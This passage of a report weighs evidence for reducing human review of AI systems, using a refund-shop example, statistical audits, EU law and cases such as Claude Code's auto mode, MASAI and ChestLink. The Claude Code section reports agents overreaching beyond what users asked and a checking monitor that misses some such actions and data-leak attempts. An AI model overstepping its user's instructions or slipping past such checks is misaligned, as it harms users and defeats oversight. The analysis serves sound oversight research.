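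Testing many cut-offs normally requires a stricter standard for each. The operator can avoid this by choosing an order, usually from strictest to loosest, without looking at the calibration data, then testing the cut-offs in that order and stopping at the first failure.

For example, the shop could draw 300 damaged-goods requests at random, regardless of score, and have reviewers decide all of them. It would review about 90 of these anyway, so the test adds about 210 reviews, or 840 euros. The shop accepts an error rate of up to 5%, and a 5% chance of approving a cut-off whose true error rate is higher. The figures below are consistent with the error rates from its log and audit.

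| Share of drafts released | Released in the sample | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 60% | 180 | 2 | 0.5% | Pass |
| 70% (today's cut-off) | 210 | 4 | 1.9% | Pass |
| 75% | 225 | 7 | 12% | Fail, so testing stops |
| 80% | 240 | 13 | – | Not tested |

At a 75% cut-off, the observed error rate is 3.1%, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate is below 5%. The shop therefore keeps its current cut-off.

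The guarantee covers the average over all released drafts, so it can hold even when one group of them has a high error rate. Going from 70% to 75% would release 15 more drafts from the sample, three of them wrong. At that rate, each extra draft would cost an average of 10 euros in errors and save a 4-euro review. Yet the 75% setting would have passed easily if the shop had set its limit at 8%, the break-even error rate for a review. The shop should therefore keep the limit on the average error rate well below the break-even rate, or test the extra drafts separately.

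*Learn then Test* works with any model, but it may find no acceptable cut-off if the model's confidence signal is too poor. Its guarantee requires that the calibration cases be independent and resemble future ones. The shop's ordinary log would not work for calibration, because it has no verdicts on released drafts.

The original method uses one fixed batch of data. If an operator keeps adding cases and testing again, the chance that a cut-off passes by luck rises. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses this by running a separate e-process for each cut-off, so the guarantee holds throughout continuous monitoring.

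### What the refund shop should do

For each group of drafts, the shop can now compare the monthly cost of review with the cost of the errors it would prevent. The ranges for released drafts come from the audit's 95% intervals.

| Group | Drafts | Cost of review | Errors prevented | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Lost parcels, escalated | 400 | €1,600 | €2,000 | Keep review |
| Lost parcels, released | 4,600 | €18,400 | €0 (up to about €3,750) | Keep releasing |
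| Damaged goods, escalated | 900 | €3,600 | €18,000 | Keep review |
| Damaged goods, released | 2,100 | €8,400 | €2,000 (about €550 to €7,000) | Keep releasing |
| Subscriptions, escalated | 700 | €2,800 | €5,000 | Keep review |
| Subscriptions, released | 1,300 | €5,200 | €6,000 (about €2,800 to €12,150) | Audit more first |

The shop does not yet have grounds to stop reviewing any group. Closing the lost-parcel queue, which looked like the best candidate, would save 1,600 euros but let through errors costing 2,000 euros. It may still be worth ending review for the higher-scoring half of that queue if few of the overturned drafts were in it. Because the shop would have found this split by looking at the log, it should test the split on the next month's drafts before ending review for that half.

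For the released subscription drafts, the question is instead whether to add review. The best estimate is that adding it would yield a net gain of 800 euros a month. But the interval for the drafts' error rate runs from about 4% to 19%, which includes the 8% threshold, so review could also lose money.

The shop doesn't need to know the exact error rate. Showing that 9.2% is above 8% would take more than 2,000 audits and cost more than the shop would lose in ten months by guessing wrong. The greater risk is a much higher rate, because at 15%, releasing the drafts costs 4,550 euros a month more than reviewing them. The shop could decide now to audit 260 of next month's drafts, for 1,040 euros, and to review the whole family if at least 30 are wrong. If the true rate were 15%, this test would trigger a review about 95% of the time. With fewer than 30 errors, the shop would go on releasing and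 auditing.

The lost-parcel decision depends heavily on assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. Each time a reviewer wrongly overturns a correct draft, the shop loses the 50 euros that a correct overturn would have saved and pays another 50 for the new mistake. Five wrong overturns among the 40 would be enough to make the reviews a net loss.

If reviewers approve drafts without reading them, review has already ended in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that agents that need human approval then have more autonomy than the policy states. It recommends that operators support any claim of human control with evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject, and whether they notice planted errors.

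### Published schemes for widening autonomy

Several recent works propose general rules for giving an AI system more freedom as its record improves. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the most explicit sets of rules. The system has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then proposes outputs that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

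To move up, a skill has to meet these conditions over a set number of consecutive outputs, called a window:

- People corrected a smaller share of outputs than they did three windows earlier.
- The share is also below a fixed limit.
- If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs reach its quality threshold.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

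A skill is demoted automatically when its correction rate rises above a second limit or the requests become too unfamiliar. To regain the level, it has to meet all the conditions again.

Promoting individual skills rather than the whole system is sensible, since the shop's three families differ so much. But the rule has gaps. It requires improvement, so a skill with no corrections in either window can never qualify. It also sets no window size, which matters because 20 clean outputs would rule out only error rates above 14%. And once a system acts alone, people correct it only when they notice a problem, so the correction rate may stay low while errors increase. Random audits would detect that increase. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors periodically.

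Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, don't test the promotion rule. In their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, a language model scored another model's answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on an expert's methods. When requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a change of technique restored it. They report no confidence intervals and describe the pilot as an illustration.

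GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, similarly advises that an agent first suggest actions, then act with approval, then run alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each step, the operator should set a success rate that the agent must reach "over enough instances". GitLab doesn't say how many are enough, and the table of sample sizes above shows that the number could be 36 or several thousand.

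GitLab also reverses the burden of proof once an agent has passed, so staff should regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't widened. This guards against review that continues out of habit, but it encourages teams to check the data repeatedly, and they then need a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks. GitLab supports this approach with one example, an unnamed company that piloted AI code review with a few teams, extended it when it proved useful, and later let an agent attempt fixes before a person's final check. GitLab gives no error rates for the example.

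Other proposals specify the records but leave the threshold to the operator. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) collects incident reports and the rates of overrides, rejections and escalations, and keeps a human sign-off. The protocol can store this evidence but can't set the acceptable level of risk for every field. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, each with its own evidence. At the second-highest level, people only audit samples of the work. At the highest, an agent may merge and deploy code on its own only if staff can replay its records and a decline in test results automatically revokes the permission.

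*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing whose agents can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval. They still need a person's consent to write elsewhere or submit a job. Letting an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended would require evidence that it can do so reliably without correction, and the system is now collecting that evidence.

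Many developers and governments support loosening supervision of an AI system once it has proved reliable. There is much less evidence on which rule for doing so works best, or on how often any of these rules loosens supervision of a system that isn't ready. For now, the case for these rules rests mainly on sampling statistics, which provide little support for a rule without a sample size or an error limit.

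### Bringing review back

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that demotion may reasonably be faster than promotion. Promotion should require current evidence that applies to the new permission, so success at analysing trades, for example, doesn't justify letting an agent place them. To stop a system from switching repeatedly between levels, the operator can impose a waiting period after each change or set the limit for demotion above the limit for promotion.

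Restoring review quickly makes sense when errors are expensive, but when they cost little, restoring it can be the more expensive mistake. Reviewing all the lost-parcel drafts that the shop now releases would cost 18,400 euros a month and more than triple the reviewers' workload, from 2,000 cases to 6,600. A shop that had reduced its staff might not be able to do it.

The shop could therefore restore full review of lost parcels only if a monthly audit of 230 drafts finds at least 12 errors. If 8% of the drafts were wrong, the audit would find that many about 96% of the time. If 1% were wrong, it would almost never do so. Errors on the serious list need a different trigger, because a single leak of bank details is reason enough to restore full review.

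### Tasks that should keep review

For some tasks, no realistic amount of evidence is enough. Suppose a wrong action would cost 10 million euros and a review still costs 4 euros. The break-even error rate is then 1 in 2.5 million, so by the rule of three the operator would need 7.5 million cases without an error. Few operators will have that many comparable cases. If the harm is also irreversible, such as deaths or the loss of the only copy of a database, the operator can't undo the error that shows its estimate was wrong.

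Jarmak recommends a permanent approval floor for such actions, so that they always require human authorisation, whatever the record. Jarmak thinks most teams should keep most consequential actions below full autonomy today, because the evidence for full autonomy is thin and covers only particular actions. Operators should test whether reviewers understand what they approve, so that approval is a real check. Before seeing the answer, reviewers should be able to predict which resources an action will affect, say how to undo it and find the evidence for the agent's claims.

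The law also requires human oversight for some tasks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output beforehand, but for remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An operator can therefore meet Article 14 with less than full review, but people must still be able to intervene even if the error rate is low.

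These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. For stand-alone systems, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned, and ordinary refund requests are not on the list.

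Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. According to guidance from EU data-protection authorities, a decision still falls under the article if human involvement is only token. A refused refund for a lamp probably isn't significant enough to count, but a refused loan normally is.

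### Should people approve every action?

Some organisations go further than the law and require a person to approve everything an agent does. Anthropic opposes making this a general requirement. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes the company's researchers as saying that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The researchers would rather ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

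Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Anthropic's alternative is to let users approve a whole plan before work begins and step in later if they want to. Users can also require approval for chosen actions, so that an agent can read a calendar freely, for instance, but must ask before sending invitations. In an experiment by the company, 86% of testers approved a planted dangerous command, which supports the claim that prompts alone are weak protection.

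Reviews are also expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the language model's tokens made up 20% to 25%.

There are good arguments for keeping approval before an action. It is the only form of review that can prevent irreversible harm, and a plan approved in advance doesn't cover actions outside it, such as one that an attacker's hidden instructions cause halfway through. Approval also makes a named person responsible. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there. People also aren't always as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each of an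 assistant's actions stopped about 60% of its overreach. Anthropic also sells the agent in question and gains if customers can use it with fewer interruptions.

Most of the evidence against requiring human approval comes from long runs of mostly harmless requests, which is what a rule covering every action produces. The evidence is much weaker against requiring approval only for a few serious actions, where requests are rare and reviewers have time to read them. A blanket rule probably makes review of those serious actions worse, because a reviewer who has just clicked through 50 file listings is less able to judge a command that deletes the files. An operator that must keep a blanket rule can at least plant errors among the serious actions and measure how many its reviewers stop.

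## What happened when organisations reduced human review?

When an operator stops reviewing a task, its log usually shows fewer errors, whether or not the work has improved. If the refund shop closed its lost-parcel queue, recorded overturns would fall from 500 a month to 460, because the 40 wrong drafts that reviewers used to catch would go to customers. To find out whether the change did harm, an operator needs a measure of error that doesn't depend on the review it removed, and few of the organisations that have published results have one.

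### Claude Code: a model takes over most approvals

Claude Code used to require the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a model decides on most actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Users who had pinned another setting kept it, and large business customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week.

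Many commands already ran without review under the old prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so it added a check on commands that users with those rules had not been reviewing, but it removed a check for users who had read every prompt carefully.

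Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which of the agent's actions a model checks. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control. The model checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing it.

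The checking model compares each action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first pass is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second pass writes out its reasoning and may allow the action.

Most blocked actions never reach a person. The agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and hands over to the user. This interrupts the user less, but because people don't review most blocks, a record of them doesn't show how many were justified.

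#### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions and published the results for the first pass alone and for both passes together.

| Test set | Actions | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
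| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second pass removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the tests didn't measure. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the check would stop about eight of the 10 dangerous ones, miss about two, and block about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would then be mistakes, but they would do little harm because the agent usually finds another route.

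The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took all 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

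Anthropic accepts that people who carefully check every action may be worse off with auto mode. It calls auto mode's check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it announced the new default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic justifies the change by comparing auto mode with typical users, who often approve actions without reading them, as most of its 1,053 testers did. Outside testers later found weaknesses in the check. Anthropic strengthened it, but it still missed 7% of their attempts, down from 12%.

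#### Why the flagged sessions are weak evidence

Anthropic's evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, was anything the grading model rated 7 or more out of 10. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

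Users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for much of his work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of approval are equally good, because more of those sessions involve systems where a serious accident is possible.

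The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 (6.3%) contain serious harm. They flag 3,000 automatic sessions, and 72 (2.4%) contain serious harm. These shares match Anthropic's data, but the automatic mode has nine more sessions with serious harm. To rule this out, a reader would need the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the safety systems flagged.

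Other differences could bias the comparison for or against auto mode. Automatic sessions may include more actions, and therefore more chances for the agent to do damage, which would make auto mode's advantage larger than it looks. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. They also took place before the default changed, so users in the automatic group had chosen the mode, whereas many users since August have been given it by default.

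A company with this many users could randomly assign new users to one default or the other, then compare serious harm per 1,000 sessions. If harm occurred in one manual session in 1,000 and the check halved that rate, about 47,000 sessions in each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Users could still change the setting, but comparing everyone by the default they were assigned would avoid bias from users choosing their own setting.

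#### What customers kept under review

According to Vorwerck, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Neither figure measures errors, and the adopters may have been more active programmers to begin with.

The customers in Vorwerck's article still review some work themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads every comment before the agent posts it on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a manager set the automatic check not to approve messages to other people. Both kept human review for actions where a mistake would affect someone else and be hard to undo, regardless of the agent's record on those actions.

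At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included an action that the check blocked. The company takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but a check that blocked harmless actions at random could produce the same figure. Anthropic selected these customers for an article promoting the feature, and none of them reports how many harmful actions got through.

### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

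Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one would be enough for most women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

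Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. If that means 44% fewer readings, about 88% of the mammograms had only one reader. Every mammogram still had at least one reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

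An interval cancer is close to a silent error, because the programme had told the woman that it found nothing. Some of these cancers will have grown after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. But symptoms or later tests reveal interval cancers whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram, so the trial could count missed cancers without relying on the reading it had reduced.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
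|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

#### What "non-inferior" means

Before the trial, the researchers decided that the new method would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. They did not set out to show that it misses fewer cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20.

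The results support the conclusion that cutting the reading work by 44% didn't make interval cancers much more common. Lund University's summary reports fewer missed cancers, but the difference, 82 to 93, could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a rate 18% higher, which would mean roughly 17 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The smaller number of aggressive cancers is encouraging, but the researchers describe it without presenting it as a tested result.

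The trial's researchers could also confirm that cancer detection hadn't fallen, years before they could count the interval cancers. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and false alarms were equally common, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The last participants completed their two-year follow-up by December 2025.

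#### What the extra detections leave open

The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, an increase of 29%. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many women in the standard group therefore probably had cancers like the extra 80 that didn't cause symptoms within two years. The trial counted these women as correctly cleared.

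Some of those cancers would otherwise have been found at later screenings, and finding them earlier may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which, and the published figures don't include deaths. Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive (able to spread), which makes early detection look more worthwhile.

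The trial tested fewer second readings together with AI marks on the images. It doesn't show that a hospital could drop the second reader without adding the marks, because the marks may have made up for the missing reader. The risk score alone would be a weaker reason to make the change. In the comparison of software versions, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers, which are the hardest to find, would have had only one reader.

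According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started using the method. Unless they randomly assign some women to stay on double reading, they will have no comparison group of their own and will have to watch for a rise in interval cancers over time.

### ChestLink: permission to work alone, but few chances to do it

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, but a radiologist normally has to write a report on each one. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It was the first fully autonomous medical-imaging product to receive a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU.

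Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes how a hospital should introduce autonomous reporting. The hospital first runs the tool on its old X-rays to estimate how many the tool could report. The tool then drafts reports on new X-rays while staff from the hospital and Oxipit check them. In the last stage, the tool reports alone.

This sequence avoids selective labels during the first two stages, because people check the X-rays that the tool classifies as normal as well as the doubtful ones. The refund shop has no such period, since it never reviewed its high-scoring drafts. However, Oxipit's outline gives no error limit or number of X-rays for moving between stages. In the last stage, people also stop checking the X-rays that the tool classifies as normal.

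#### Ten abnormal X-rays among 130

The clearest independent figures come from a test of a commercial tool of this kind on past X-rays from four Danish hospitals. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared the tool's results for 1,529 patients with the judgment of three specialist radiologists. The tool recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings.

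An operator deciding whether to stop review needs to know what share of the X-rays cleared by the tool were abnormal. In the same data, the tool cleared 130 X-rays, 10 of which were abnormal. So 7.7% of the X-rays that no radiologist would have reviewed had some abnormality, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14%. The 99.1% looks much better because it is a share of all abnormal X-rays, most of which are easy to recognise.

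Radiologists would not necessarily have done better. The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal cases. This overstates how much the radiologists missed, because the specialists counted minor findings as abnormal, and a radiologist may see an old, harmless change but not report it. The original reports included 93.5% of critical findings, while the tool caught 99.8%.

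The tool could have correctly reported only 7.8% of all the X-rays. Plesner says in a press release from RSNA, the North American society of radiologists, that a later study found over 20% could be reported automatically, with fewer clinically relevant errors than at present. Plesner still wants a trial on new patients before hospitals adopt the method widely.

#### Two hospitals, two kinds of patient

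How much work such a tool can take over depends heavily on who the patients are.

| Setting | Patients | Share of X-rays the tool could report | Does a radiologist still sign? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Four Danish hospitals (past X-rays) | Emergency, ward and outpatients, 28% with normal X-rays | 7.8% | Yes, the tool was only tested |
| Leiden University Medical Centre | A teaching hospital's patients, about half with normal X-rays | 15–20% | Yes, for legal reasons |
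| Šeškinės Poliklinika, Lithuania | Mostly healthy people having checks for work | about 80% | Yes, for reimbursement |

Oxipit reports that in a test at Leiden on about 20,000 old and new X-rays, ChestLink recognised 99.9% of the abnormal ones. If half of the X-rays were abnormal, the tool missed about 10, or roughly 0.3% of the 3,000 to 4,000 it cleared. In Denmark, the corresponding figure was 7.7%. The tools, their settings or the definition of "abnormal" may have differed. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Without one, an operator can't safely assume that an error rate measured at one hospital will apply at another.

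Leiden has not let the tool report X-rays without a doctor. Oxipit says that Dutch medical law and the EU AI Act require a doctor to confirm a result before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. Dutch law is probably the main obstacle, since Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require approval of each output. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and before it adopted AI, radiologists spent 3 to 4 minutes on each. Reporting 15% to 20% of them automatically would save at most 170 to 310 hours a year, and less while a doctor still has to sign the reports.

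The Lithuanian clinic has gone further. Oxipit reports that the examining doctor there can act on ChestLink's result without waiting for a radiologist. But payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. The radiologist's review now seems to come after the doctor can act on the result rather than before, which saves the patient time but may save the radiologist very little.

The clinic says that doctors save time and patients wait less, but it is still looking for ways to measure both. In its account, Oxipit doesn't say how many of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared later turned out to be abnormal, which would show whether the change was safe. The radiologists could provide that figure if they really reread the images when they sign.

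#### Why some radiologists want random checks

Nash and colleagues explain that the UK's medical radiation rules currently prevent autonomous reporting because a person must sign off each report. They want any future system to include random audits. Hospitals now find mistakes partly by comparing radiologists' reports, which they can't do for X-rays that no radiologist reads. Relying on staff to report harm wouldn't be enough either, because they report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

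They also expect the change to affect the radiologists who remain. If software removes the normal X-rays, radiologists will see a higher proportion of difficult and abnormal ones, and may become less sure of what normal looks like. This fits the earlier finding that people raise more false alarms when the thing they are looking for becomes common. Mixing some randomly chosen normal X-rays into radiologists' lists could help with this and also provide the audit.

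Advice based on a correct reading of the image may still be wrong for the patient. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An audit that only checks whether the image was normal would miss this kind of error, so the auditor also needs to see the doctor's request.

### PegasusAI Studio: waiting for the evidence

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets AI agents write and repair large scientific computations that run on shared computers. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes; at "approve", it makes changes but needs consent for riskier ones; and at "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and the team has so far decided against moving any class of actions to "autopilot".

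Agents may already read data and edit the user's own project files without asking, and Claude Code exempts the same kind of work from its check. The designers of both systems allowed this because such actions can do only limited damage, and they didn't require the agent to build up a good record first. Agents need consent to write elsewhere in the user's home directory because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. They also need consent to submit jobs, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

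The team's best example of a repaired job is a computation that reconstructs images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. After two failed runs, an agent found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. The third run finished without errors, less than an hour after the first failure. Agents might one day resubmit such jobs unattended, but the team doesn't treat this success as grounds for removing approval. It selected its own case studies, and most users so far have been the system's developers or collaborators who already know the software.

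To collect better evidence, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help after each failed job, whether they ran the job again and how that run ended. The user then answers one question about whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The team had no answers to analyse when it published the paper.

These records will support a decision only if the team can tell which repairs the user corrected before resubmitting. A job can also finish without errors but produce a wrong scientific result, so an expert needs to check the output of some successful runs.

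### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The table ranks the evidence from these cases by how well it can show whether reducing review caused more errors.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | MASAI: 82 interval cancers with AI, 93 without | Whether the change itself made missed cancers much more common | Slow, and tests the whole package together |
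| Audit against independent verdicts | Plesner and colleagues: 10 of 130 cleared X-rays were abnormal | The error rate among cases that would lose review | Says little about how people will behave once review ends |
| Comparison of users who chose their mode | Anthropic: serious harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones | Whether there is an obvious warning sign in real use | The groups may do different work |
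| Before-and-after figures | Vorwerck: nine times longer between interruptions | Whether work speeded up | Other things change too, and speed says nothing about errors |
| Approval rate alone | Anthropic: users approve 93% to 97% of prompts | How often people say yes | Good outputs and careless reviewers give the same figure |

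## Does the evidence still hold after the model or the work changes?

The MASAI trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported its final results in 2026, when newer versions of the screening software already existed. Any record of a system's errors likewise describes one version doing the work it received at the time. The model, the cases, the users and the reviewers can all change, and each change undermines a different part of the evidence for ending review.

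### A new model version

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it wrong on cases it used to get right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, using a task that resembles reviewing, in which a model grades how relevant a passage is to a search query. For each of two sets of instructions, they changed only the model and compared its grades with human ones. One set asked for a grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings. The accuracy ranges below cover two sets of queries.

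| Update | Instructions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Direct grade | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Question list | 39–50% | 45–51% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct grade | 47–59% | 54–62% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Direct grade | 45–52% | 47–51% | 2.3% |

The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, not of the old model's correct grades as Yu and colleagues describe it, because accuracy fell by more than 28.0% of those correct grades. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o mini had got right. With the question list, the same update improved accuracy. So when a supplier claims that a new model is better, an operator learns little about how it will perform with the operator's own instructions.

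The old cut-off may also fail after an update. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether confidence could identify correct answers that became wrong when small open models were updated. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked a spoiled answer as riskier than a preserved one 82% to 85% of the time. This comparison covered only questions the old model had answered correctly, which an operator usually can't identify. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. No signal worked best for every task and update.

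The reviewers' verdicts are a part of the old record that remains useful after an update. The right decision on a stored refund request is the same whichever model drafts it, so the verdicts can be used to check the next version's decisions.

### Different cases

The refund assistant gets 6.6% of all requests wrong, including silent errors, and does worst on damaged goods. If damaged-goods requests doubled and nothing else changed, the overall error rate would rise to 8.2%, even though the assistant would be no worse at any of the three task families.

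Medical figures show how large this effect can be. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the first two phases of a Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic that took on more surveillance patients would seem to have better doctors, even if their skill had not changed.

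Separate rates for each task family solve this problem, but they don't help when the cases within a family change. Suppose the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers, and 1,000 of the 4,600 lost-parcel drafts it releases each month now concern them. The old audit included no locker deliveries, so its clean result is no evidence about them. If 10% of the locker drafts are wrong, those drafts are worth reviewing, but the monthly audit of 230 drafts would include only about 50 of them and find about five errors, well short of the 12 needed to restore review. The shop should treat locker deliveries as a new task family with no record.

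Moving a system to a new site changes the cases all at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already used in hospitals, that outside researchers tested on other patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time.

Cases can also drift without any obvious event. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The rates often changed more while one model was in service than when the next model arrived. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

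### Users who adapt

Ending review can change what users do, and evidence collected beforehand can't include their reaction. If word spreads that the refund assistant pays lost-parcel claims within seconds, more people may make false ones. Even with the same model and instructions, an extra 400 false claims a month, all paid, would raise the error rate among released lost-parcel drafts from almost zero to the break-even rate of 8%.

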